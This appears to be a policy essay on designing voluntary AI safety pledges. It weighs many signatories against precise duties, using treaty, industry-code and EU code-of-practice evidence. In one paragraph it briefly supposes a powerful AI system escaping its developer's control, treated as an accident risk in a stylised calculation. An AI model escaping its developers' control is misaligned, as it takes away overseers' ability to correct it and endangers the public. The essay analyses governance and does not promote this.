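A pledge on elections shows where broad sign-up helps most. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as a faked recording of a candidate or a false announcement of where to vote. The total later rose to 27. The accord needed many signatories because the company whose software makes a fake is usually not the one whose network spreads it. Signatories included the AI developers OpenAI, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning firm, as well as the social media companies Meta, TikTok and X.

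These companies had very different businesses and rules about what users may post, and the wording accommodated all of them. The signatories promised to seek to detect deceptive election content on their platforms and to seek to address it "appropriately", but they did not promise to remove it. A platform could label a fake, delete it or decide to leave it up, and in each case claim to have addressed it appropriately.

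When the Brennan Center reviewed the accord in 2025, it had to rely mostly on the companies' own reports. These reports can show that a company built a labelling tool or trained some election officials, but they're a poor guide to how many fakes the tool missed. The accord may well have done some good, since it got model developers and social networks to discuss the same problem months before the American election. But the loose wording that let them all sign also makes it hard to tell what any of them changed.

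The accord also had a weakness that better wording would not have fixed. Someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice needs only one program that will do it, and that program can come from a developer that didn't sign.

### How much the five firms would add

The invented firms from earlier can show when a longer list of signatories is worth a weaker text. The strictest precise duties they will accept are at levels 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. Suppose they currently test at levels 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, a total effort of 20, so each does slightly less than it is willing to promise. This example ignores the strictest firm's refusal to sign weak texts. It also assumes that signatories do what they promise, and that firms which don't sign or already exceed the duty keep testing at their current levels.

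| Text | Firms that sign | Effort added | Lowest effort afterwards | Highest effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, level 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Precise, level 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Precise, level 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Precise, level 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Precise, level 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| "Appropriate testing" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The text at level 6 adds the most, even though two firms don't sign it. The second firm goes from 5 to 6 and the third from 4 to 6, for a total of three extra units. The text at level 2 gets every signature but adds one unit, because four of the five firms already meet it. The vague text also gets every signature, but no firm changes what it does.

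If safety depends on the firms' total effort, the convenor should therefore publish the text at level 6 and accept that two firms won't sign. But total effort is not always what matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' earlier assumption that the amount of a public good (something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it) is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If several farmers each build a stretch of the same sea wall, for instance, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In a short correction to that paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

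The best text for the five firms depends on which rule applies. If safety depends on the least careful firm, only the text at level 2 helps, because it raises the lowest effort from 1 to 2. The text at level 6, which looked best earlier, has no effect. If safety depends on the most careful firm, only the text at level 9 helps, and its single signatory could make the same promise alone.

### Which AI risks fit which rule

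Protection against deliberate misuse depends mostly on the least careful company. A person who wants help making a chemical weapon can try several models and use whichever one does not refuse, and a thief needs to copy only one company's weights. The strictest company's extra years of work do very little to protect the public from such people if a careless rival offers an equally capable model.

The least careful firm is dangerous only if its model can do the harm, so a convenor worried about misuse should want every company with a sufficiently capable model to sign, and can leave out software vendors without losing much. The least careful firm may also be one the convenor never invited. If a sixth firm with an equally capable model tests at level 0, the minimum stays at 0 even if all five invited firms sign and obey the text.

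Harm to a company's own users fits the total-effort rule better. If one company makes its chatbot less likely to give dangerous medical advice, its customers are safer regardless of what other companies do. The total should be weighted by the number of users, since an extra unit of testing protects more people on a product with 500 million users than on one with 50,000. For this kind of harm, a strict pledge signed by a few large companies is probably the better choice.

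Some safety research follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to monitor what a model is doing, the others can copy it. Having many companies sign a pledge doesn't help anyone discover the method, though it may help the method spread afterwards.

The accident AI researchers worry about most, a powerful system that escapes its developer's control, falls in between. Every company that builds such systems adds to the chance of an accident, but a careless company adds far more than a careful one. Suppose a firm testing at level 0 has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and each further level of testing halves it. At their present levels, the five firms' chances add up to about 8.5 percentage points, of which the least careful firm accounts for 5. The text at level 2 halves that firm's chance, which removes 2.5 points from the total. The text at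 level 4 removes about 1.9 points, and the text at level 6 about 0.6.

The halving is made up, but something like it is plausible, because the first weeks of testing usually find the easiest faults. If so, a weak, precise text that every firm signs can do more than a strict one even when the risks add up. This is the example's best argument for breadth, but it doesn't support the vague text, because that text leaves the careless firm at level 1.

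People may cooperate more readily when the weakest link decides the outcome. Under that rule, anyone who contributes less than the rest lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, so they gain less by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, where the largest contribution decides the outcome. AI companies may cooperate less than this suggests, since most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people outside the companies.

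The example also assumes that careful firms don't relax, but a low common standard can lead them to, even though they remain free to exceed it. If the strictest firm sees rivals get public credit for level 2 and lets its own testing slip from 8 to 6, the text at level 2 adds one unit of testing and loses two.

### Why good compliance may mean an easy treaty

Governments keep most of their treaties and seldom need the threat of punishment to do so. Some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters, and that most violations come from confusion or lack of means. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) offered a less optimistic explanation, that governments mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they were going to do anyway.

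They illustrate the mistake with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse can avoid wrong notes by playing easier music, so she needs to account for the difficulty of the pieces when comparing the counts.

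For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is stringency, which Downs and colleagues call depth. Cold War arms control was often shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first round of American–Soviet strategic arms talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers roughly where it was. The second round's treaty required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both governments could comply while carrying out most of what they had planned.

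Even the Montreal Protocol looks less impressive on this test. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought it mainly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and add that most of the reductions came before ratification. This doubt is fair for the protocol's first targets, but it applies less to the later agreements to end production altogether, which went well beyond those targets.

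Deeper treaties generally need stronger enforcement because countries have more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%, and calculate how long each must be ready to punish the other for breaking a deal to lower them. A 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs. The largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%, and it requires a threat to punish forever. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is a problem for pledges that contain no penalty. Such pledges can rely only on goodwill and embarrassment, which will probably support a duty only slightly above what each firm already does.

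A perfect compliance record can be a bad sign. If all five firms keep a promise at level 2, total effort rises by one unit. If three firms instead promise level 6 and one of them cheats, going from 4 only to 5, total effort still rises by two units, even though a newspaper would report a broken promise rather than full compliance.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was one of the most ambitious arms control agreements ever made, and its parties broke it repeatedly. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both were closer to 36,000. Critics could identify that violation because the treaty gave a figure. If the treaty had only required "an appropriate size", the same ships could have been counted as compliant.

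Other treaties gained consensus by dropping their substantive requirements. According to Downs and colleagues, the governments behind the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. This is only one case, and the failure may have had more complicated causes. Downs and colleagues also say they do not know whether governments must sometimes choose between solving a problem and including everyone.

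### When members can have different duties

Gilligan argues that treaty makers often do not have to choose between broad membership and strict terms. Many treaties set a separate limit for each country, so a reluctant member can have an easy limit without loosening anyone else's. The usual argument for small agreements assumes that every member must adopt the same policy. If countries vote on one pollution limit for all, for example, adding countries that want to pollute more raises the limit.

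Gilligan works through an example with five states. Without a treaty, four would choose a pollution level of 1 and the fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6. Each would like the others not to pollute at all. One of the four proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state, which takes effect only if every invited state accepts.

| | Proposer | Three similar states, each | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
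|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty of all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |

The broader treaty is better, and three of the four committed states also make much deeper cuts under it. They benefit from the reluctant state's reduction, so the proposer can ask more of them before they walk away. If the reluctant state is left out, the others lose both its reduction and the extra cuts they would have made in return.

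If each firm in the five-firm example signed a precise duty at its own ceiling, total effort would rise from 20 to 9 + 7 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 28. This gain of eight is well over twice the gain from the best common text. The lowest effort would rise to 2 and the highest to 9, so the result would be at least as good under each of Hirshleifer's rules.

But a convenor of AI companies doesn't know exactly how much each company will accept, as the proposer in Gilligan's model does. If it asks the companies to name their own level, each has every reason to name what it is already doing, and total effort stays at 20. The Seoul commitments allowed different duties for different companies, but without the bargaining that makes such commitments deep in Gilligan's model. The model also assumes that a single refusal stops the treaty for that round and that members punish cheats. Gilligan acknowledges that the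 unanimity rule removes the temptation to free ride. Without that rule, his reluctant state would be better off letting the others go ahead without it, and an AI company is free to stay out in the same way while others sign.

The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord each set the same duties for every signatory, although in practice some duties did not apply to some of them. They are therefore close to the case in which Gilligan expects a trade-off between breadth and depth. The euro is another example because its members share a single money supply, and European governments did argue over whether the more committed countries should go ahead first.

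### What 211 environmental treaties show

Models can only predict when a trade-off between depth and participation should appear. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for one in actual treaties. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006, all of them open to every country. They then read the texts to see which features went with more ratifications, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

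| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid available to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

The first row is the most relevant to AI pledges. Bernauer and colleagues treat numerical targets as a sign of depth, but they count a treaty as having a target whether the target is hard or easy, so the figure reflects precision at least as much as depth. Precision does seem to reduce the number of signatories. If companies behaved like countries, which is a big assumption, numerical targets in the Seoul text might have reduced its sixteen signatories to about eleven. The estimate is also rough, with a margin of error that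 runs from a loss of about 4% to nearly half.

Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not noticeably deter countries from joining. But Bernauer and colleagues concede that these provisions may have been too weak to deter anyone, and their data do not separate strong provisions from nominal ones. The result therefore may not mean that a convenor could add outside checks to a pledge without losing signatories. An AI company might object to an auditor with the power to stop a release, even if it would probably not mind one that it chooses and pays.

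The figure for aid is so large partly because treaties meant for the whole world are the most likely to include it. It is still reasonable to conclude that governments that want a reluctant country to accept a precise duty can make the duty cheaper to carry out. They did this for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, which has exact targets and 164 ratifications in these data.

The study can include only treaties that governments concluded, so it leaves out any negotiation that collapsed because the proposed terms were too precise. The true effect of precision may therefore be larger than 30%. The study also counts ratifications without measuring whether the environment improved.

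The trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it affects the first agreement among a large group of states, whose preferences differ widely, but not later agreements that build on it. Joint AI pledges have mostly started over with new texts, which may have kept the companies in the phase where the trade-off is strongest. In the theoretical model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, an agreement that starts with a small coalition can grow over time, and broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones.

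### The chemical industry's experience

Industry codes are closer to AI pledges than treaties are, because their members are competing companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems with such codes. Some firms free ride by staying out while still benefiting from the industry's better reputation. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members may sign and then not do the work (moral hazard). Broad sign-up reduces free riding but can easily make the other two problems worse.

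The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the main American association of chemical manufacturers created in 1989. Members had to adopt it or leave the association, so broad sign-up was automatic. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox note that a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

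There were still decent reasons to think this might work. Chief executives could embarrass a peer whose company lagged behind at a private meeting. Managers might come to see pollution differently, and careful companies could teach others cheap ways to reduce it. People have much the same hopes for AI pledges.

King and Lenox tested them with official figures on toxic releases from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared every plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the code, and so were companies that polluted more than similar firms. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

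A code of this kind may hide differences between the companies that sign it. Without it, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once everyone has signed the same document, good and bad companies look alike. A company that has an accident can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* identified several weaknesses in the evidence. The figures that King and Lenox used to track changes in production were unreliable, and few plants had joined or left the code, which made its effect hard to isolate. Most importantly, members already differed from non-members before they joined. A dirty firm might join because it expected trouble reducing its pollution, while another might join because it was about to clean up anyway.

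Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. They applied the method to data from 1988 to 2001 on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms.

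Air pollution fell faster at Responsible Care's members than at other firms, but membership does not seem to have been the reason. During the 1990s, members' pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size, fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for other firms. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with statistically equivalent plants outside the code, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of the analysis, it raised this measure of pollution by 7–9%, about as much as the industry's pollution normally fell in a year.

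The rise appears only in some versions of the analysis, so it is safer to conclude that the code did not help than that it did harm. That conclusion is fairly solid because the two studies reached the same main result with different methods. This result is also a reason for caution about similar comparisons of AI companies, such as the one in which the first seven White House signatories had a higher average score.

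Responsible Care was praised despite its lack of results. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that an industry representative answered the research by pointing out that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognised the programme as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that policymakers had also recommended it as a model for other industries. The code gave false reassurance because it was broad and sounded responsible, and few of the people praising it had looked at what the plants were emitting.

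False reassurance is probably a greater danger with AI than with chemicals. The law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could eventually check what the industry's code had achieved, but no public register records how carefully AI companies test their models. A hospital choosing between two suppliers that signed at Seoul might reasonably assume both had taken similar care, even if one had published a detailed framework and the other nothing.

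The 2002 reply to the research also announced that the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Both studies cover only the years before these changes, so they don't show whether a stricter version of Responsible Care worked better.

### A stricter rule for oil tankers

Rules on oil tankers provide better evidence about strictness. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues, drawing on research by Ronald Mitchell, report that discharges remained between three and thirty times the legal limit. Captains could empty their tanks far from land, where nobody was watching.

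In 1978 governments changed the rules to require tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. The new tanks were expensive because they took up space that could have carried cargo. Owners therefore had a strong incentive to avoid the requirement, but almost all complied.

The new rule was easier to check, since an inspector in port could see whether a ship had the tanks. It also carried a much stronger penalty. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for a spill. Because both changes came together, we cannot tell how much each contributed. Still, the case shows that members will sometimes obey a more demanding rule much better than a milder one if outsiders can check compliance and act on violations. None of the joint AI pledges gives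 anyone comparable power to keep a model off the market.

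## Ways to keep many signatories and precise wording

Getting many companies to sign a precisely worded pledge is hardest when they all have to accept the same duties in the same document. Governments have tried other arrangements, mostly in treaties, and the organizer of a pledge can combine several of them.

### Separate chapters

A convenor can divide a text into chapters and let each company sign only the ones it accepts. This weakens the rotating veto that Underdal described, because a company that dislikes a duty to guard model weights can no longer loosen it by threatening not to sign the other chapters.

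The European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has different chapters for different groups of developers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few that build the most advanced ones.

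| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and had signed at Seoul (8) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters, but not the Seoul commitments (13) | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
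| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Other leading developers not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Nvidia |

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories signed the whole code, and a ninth, xAI, signed only the safety chapter. That chapter is far more precise than anything in the joint pledges. For example, a company must file a report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death. But the chapter still lets each company define its own levels of acceptable risk, much as the Seoul text did.

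The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Under the third, developers of the most advanced models no longer had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which was moved to a list of optional risks. This change made the code less demanding without making its wording vaguer. The drafts do not show which company, if any, asked for it.

The two best-known objectors to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do not seem to have objected to its precision. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, so he thought it was both too vague and too strict. xAI said the copyright provisions overreached. If companies had not been able to sign the code's chapters separately, xAI would probably have refused to sign or asked for looser wording on copyright.

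Unlike the joint pledges, the code also had a law behind it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Because refusing had these disadvantages, a reluctant company would accept stricter wording. The Commission also tried to win the companies over. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told them that the code was "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

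Separate chapters make package deals harder, because a convenor cannot trade a concession on copyright for stricter testing if companies can take the concession and skip the testing. They also let each company sign only the chapters it already meets. A convenor can limit this by making one chapter compulsory for any company that wants to be called a signatory.

### Different duties for different companies

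Companies can also take on different duties within one pledge. The White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) addressed companies by role, including payment processors, app stores and cloud providers. That September, the White House (2024) announced voluntary commitments to prevent AI from producing sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages developers use as training data, pledged only to source its data responsibly and safeguard it from such images. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same pledge, and also agreed to stress-test their models repeatedly during development and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

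Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public verification, and they found that this pledge adopted some of that advice. It clearly fit duties to roles better than the 2023 commitments did. For example, Common Crawl, which has no model, was not asked to test one. But the pledge was not much more precise. Removing nude images is a fairly exact duty, but each company decides when it is appropriate, and "responsibly sourcing" data could mean almost anything. The announcement also set no deadlines and did not require the developers to report on their progress.

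Wang and colleagues cite Meta and Microsoft as companies with different obligations suited to their platforms. But the White House's entry for Meta contains no new promise. It lists things Meta "continues to" do or had already done, such as removing about 63,000 Instagram accounts involved in financial sextortion. Tailored pledges can easily fail this way, because a company that negotiates its own list can offer its existing practices. Readers will also have trouble comparing that list with other companies' lists.

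Tailoring the duties to each company also failed to bring in every important developer. Google, Meta and Stability AI had image generators but did not take on the three developers' duties, though they had all joined separate child-safety principles from the non-profit Thorn that April. The most precise duty in this area came from Congress, whose Take It Down Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown.

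### A common procedure with individual targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines binding duties on procedure with targets that each country sets for itself. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) explains that every country must submit a new national pledge every five years, supply the information needed to understand it, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. No country has a legal duty to achieve its target. The European Union wanted a duty to "implement" the pledges, but the United States refused, and the two agreed on strong reporting duties instead.

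Bodansky also explains that in a treaty "shall" usually creates an obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" only states what the parties intend or expect. By that convention "will", the firmest verb in the AI pledges, is rather soft. The same verb appears in the clause meant to make the national pledges stricter over time, under which each new pledge "will" go further than the last.

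One of these verbs nearly prevented the Paris agreement. On the last day of the conference, the supposedly final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Earlier drafts had said "should", and tired staff had reportedly changed the word by mistake. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that a binding target would apparently have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate or from both houses of Congress, which President Obama had no hope of getting. US Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed the word back to "should".

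The hosts had the correction read out as a technical one, without a debate. Some developing countries were unhappy with this, according to *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), a bulletin from the Third World Network, an advocacy group. The bulletin gives a different account of the American motive, saying that the United States wanted the same legal treatment as developing countries, which already had a "should".

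The correction weakened the obligation, but the text still clearly described the kind of target developed countries should set. A convenor who cannot get a firm promise can similarly soften the verb and keep the rest of the wording precise, so that critics can still tell what a company has failed to do.

Nearly every country joined, but the targets they chose are far too low. According to the UN Environment Programme's latest estimates, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level even if governments carry out their pledges in full, while the least damaging path still open requires a 45% cut. Many governments have also neglected their firm procedural duty to submit new pledges. The deadline was in February 2025, but only about two-thirds of countries had submitted them, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap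 Report* (2026).

The agreement may still have achieved something. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016, though cheap solar and wind power probably explains part of the slowdown. The common procedure also makes the shortfall visible, because the UN can add up pledges measured in tonnes, which nobody could do with the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

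The softer verb let President Obama join without asking Congress, but it did not keep the United States in for good. President Trump has now withdrawn twice, also without asking Congress. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UN report, partly blames the latest withdrawal for this year's worse forecast of warming, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. A company's chief executive can drop a voluntary pledge even more easily.

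### A strict text that others join later

A convenor could instead write a strict pledge for the few companies willing to sign it and let others join later. The Montreal Protocol grew this way, with trade restrictions and aid encouraging more countries to join.

The Kyoto Protocol set exact, legally binding targets for a small group of countries, and the group did not grow. Bodansky notes that these countries produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions when the protocol took effect. China, India and the United States rejected binding targets of this kind. The founding members had expected other countries to take on targets later, but those countries lost very little by staying out.

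Leaving a text open to new signatories does not attract them by itself. Companies may sign the EU code at any time, yet its list has shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on the day the European Commission first published the list. By September 2026 there were 22, including xAI. At least one small company, Accexible, disappeared from the list between April and September 2026 without a public explanation. All the leading developers that signed at the start are still on it.

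Late joiners may also resent rules they had no part in writing. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei had also openly hoped in his essay to widen America's lead over China, which gave Chinese companies another reason to stay away.

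For AI companies, this design needs a benefit that only signatories receive. A government could buy models only from signatories, or share intelligence about attempted thefts only with them. The founders should also set a date to review the text. Otherwise, if nobody else joins, they will face growing pressure to leave the pledge quietly, one at a time.

### Duties that wait for rivals

If a company would accept a strict duty as long as its rivals did too, it can sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. Requiring both a number of countries and a share of emissions meant that neither many small emitters nor a few very large ones could bring it into force alone.

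Suppose the fourth of the five invented firms will accept only level 4 because it fears losing customers to the three stricter firms. It would accept level 6 if all three were bound too. The convenor writes a precise duty at level 6 that takes effect only once four firms have signed. The fourth firm can sign without that risk, because the duty will never bind it alone. When the duty takes effect, the second firm goes from 5 to 6, the third from 4 to 6 and the fourth from 2 to 6. That adds seven units, compared with three for the same duty without the four-signature condition.

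But if the fourth firm is equally worried about the fifth, it will demand five signatures. The fifth firm accepts nothing above level 2, so the text never takes effect. A condition like this also gives the last necessary signatory great bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold for taking effect without Russia, which delayed ratifying it and won European support for joining the World Trade Organization. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, compared with less than one for the Paris Agreement.

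A conditional promise can also be insincere. A company that is sure a rival will refuse to sign can agree to a very strict text and be praised for it, without ever having to carry it out. An expiry date would help, because if too few companies signed within a year, everyone could see that the promise had lapsed and which companies had refused.

A promise that depends on rivals' promises is also an agreement among competitors, so the Sherman Act may apply. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes that protection as only partial.

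The class action of September 2026 shows how little it may take to prompt an antitrust claim. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say that the coordination largely took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed it. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Endorsing an essay is far short of signing a contract, and no court has yet accepted the plaintiffs' argument.

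Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits. Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to start work. AI companies nonetheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Lawyers were still divided in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law allows genuine safety cooperation or companies need special protection.

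The risk under competition law probably depends a good deal on what the companies promise to do. A pledge such as "We will each hire an outside evaluator once four of us have agreed to" raises costs slightly but keeps no product off the market. "We will each stop training once four of us have agreed to" restricts what customers can buy, so careful lawyers would want the government's permission first. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint pause, but it does little to justify vague wording about audits, deadlines and published reports.

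### Getting companies to promise more than they already do

In the five-firm example, a pledge would add eight units of effort if it set each firm's duty at the most that firm will accept. No pledge could add more unless rivals' promises changed what a firm will accept. But if firms choose their own duties, they can name what they already do, whether the pledge lists a different duty for each firm or sets out a Paris-style procedure.

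An outside reviewer might be able to measure each firm's current safety practices. The convenor could then ask each firm to promise a fixed improvement on its own practices.

| Rule for individual duties | Levels asked of the five firms | Firms that sign | Effort added | Lowest effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name your own level | 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Name your own level, with a minimum of 2 | 8, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
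| One level above present practice | 9, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Two levels above present practice | 10, 7, 6, 4, 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Each firm's limit | 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Asking each firm to go up one level gets every signature and adds five units, more than any common text could. A second round would take the three middle firms up another level and bring the total to the upper bound of eight, provided that the other two kept their first promise. Asking for two levels at once adds slightly more than asking for one, but the strictest and least careful firms would not sign, so it is the worse choice if the danger comes mainly from the least careful firm.

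The reviewer would need access to each company's test records and a common scale for comparing them, but nobody has yet agreed on such a scale for AI. The reviewer could begin with easily counted things, such as how many weeks outside testers have with a model before its release. A company might then lengthen the tests without improving them, so the reviewer would also have to judge the quality of the tests.

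Someone must also be able to reject a promise that is too weak. The Paris Agreement gives nobody this power. Its expert reviewers check a country's reports and progress, but they are not allowed to judge whether its target is high enough. The convenor of an AI pledge could refuse to list a company as a signatory until the reviewer confirmed that its promise went beyond what it already does. This only works if the convenor is willing to announce fewer signatories.

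A minimum standard stops the least careful company from promising next to nothing, without requiring anyone to measure the other companies. But if the convenor insists on every signature, the least willing company will set the minimum, which in the example is level 2. The minimum should therefore cover duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check, such as naming an evaluator and publishing its report by a fixed date. The individual promises should cover how much testing each company does.

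If companies expect a pledge to require more than they already do, they also have a reason to test less beforehand, so that the first improvement will be easy. The Montreal Protocol avoided a similar problem by measuring most cuts against 1986 levels, which nobody could change by the time governments signed it in 1987. The convenor of an AI pledge could likewise measure each company's improvement against its testing of the last model it released before the talks began.
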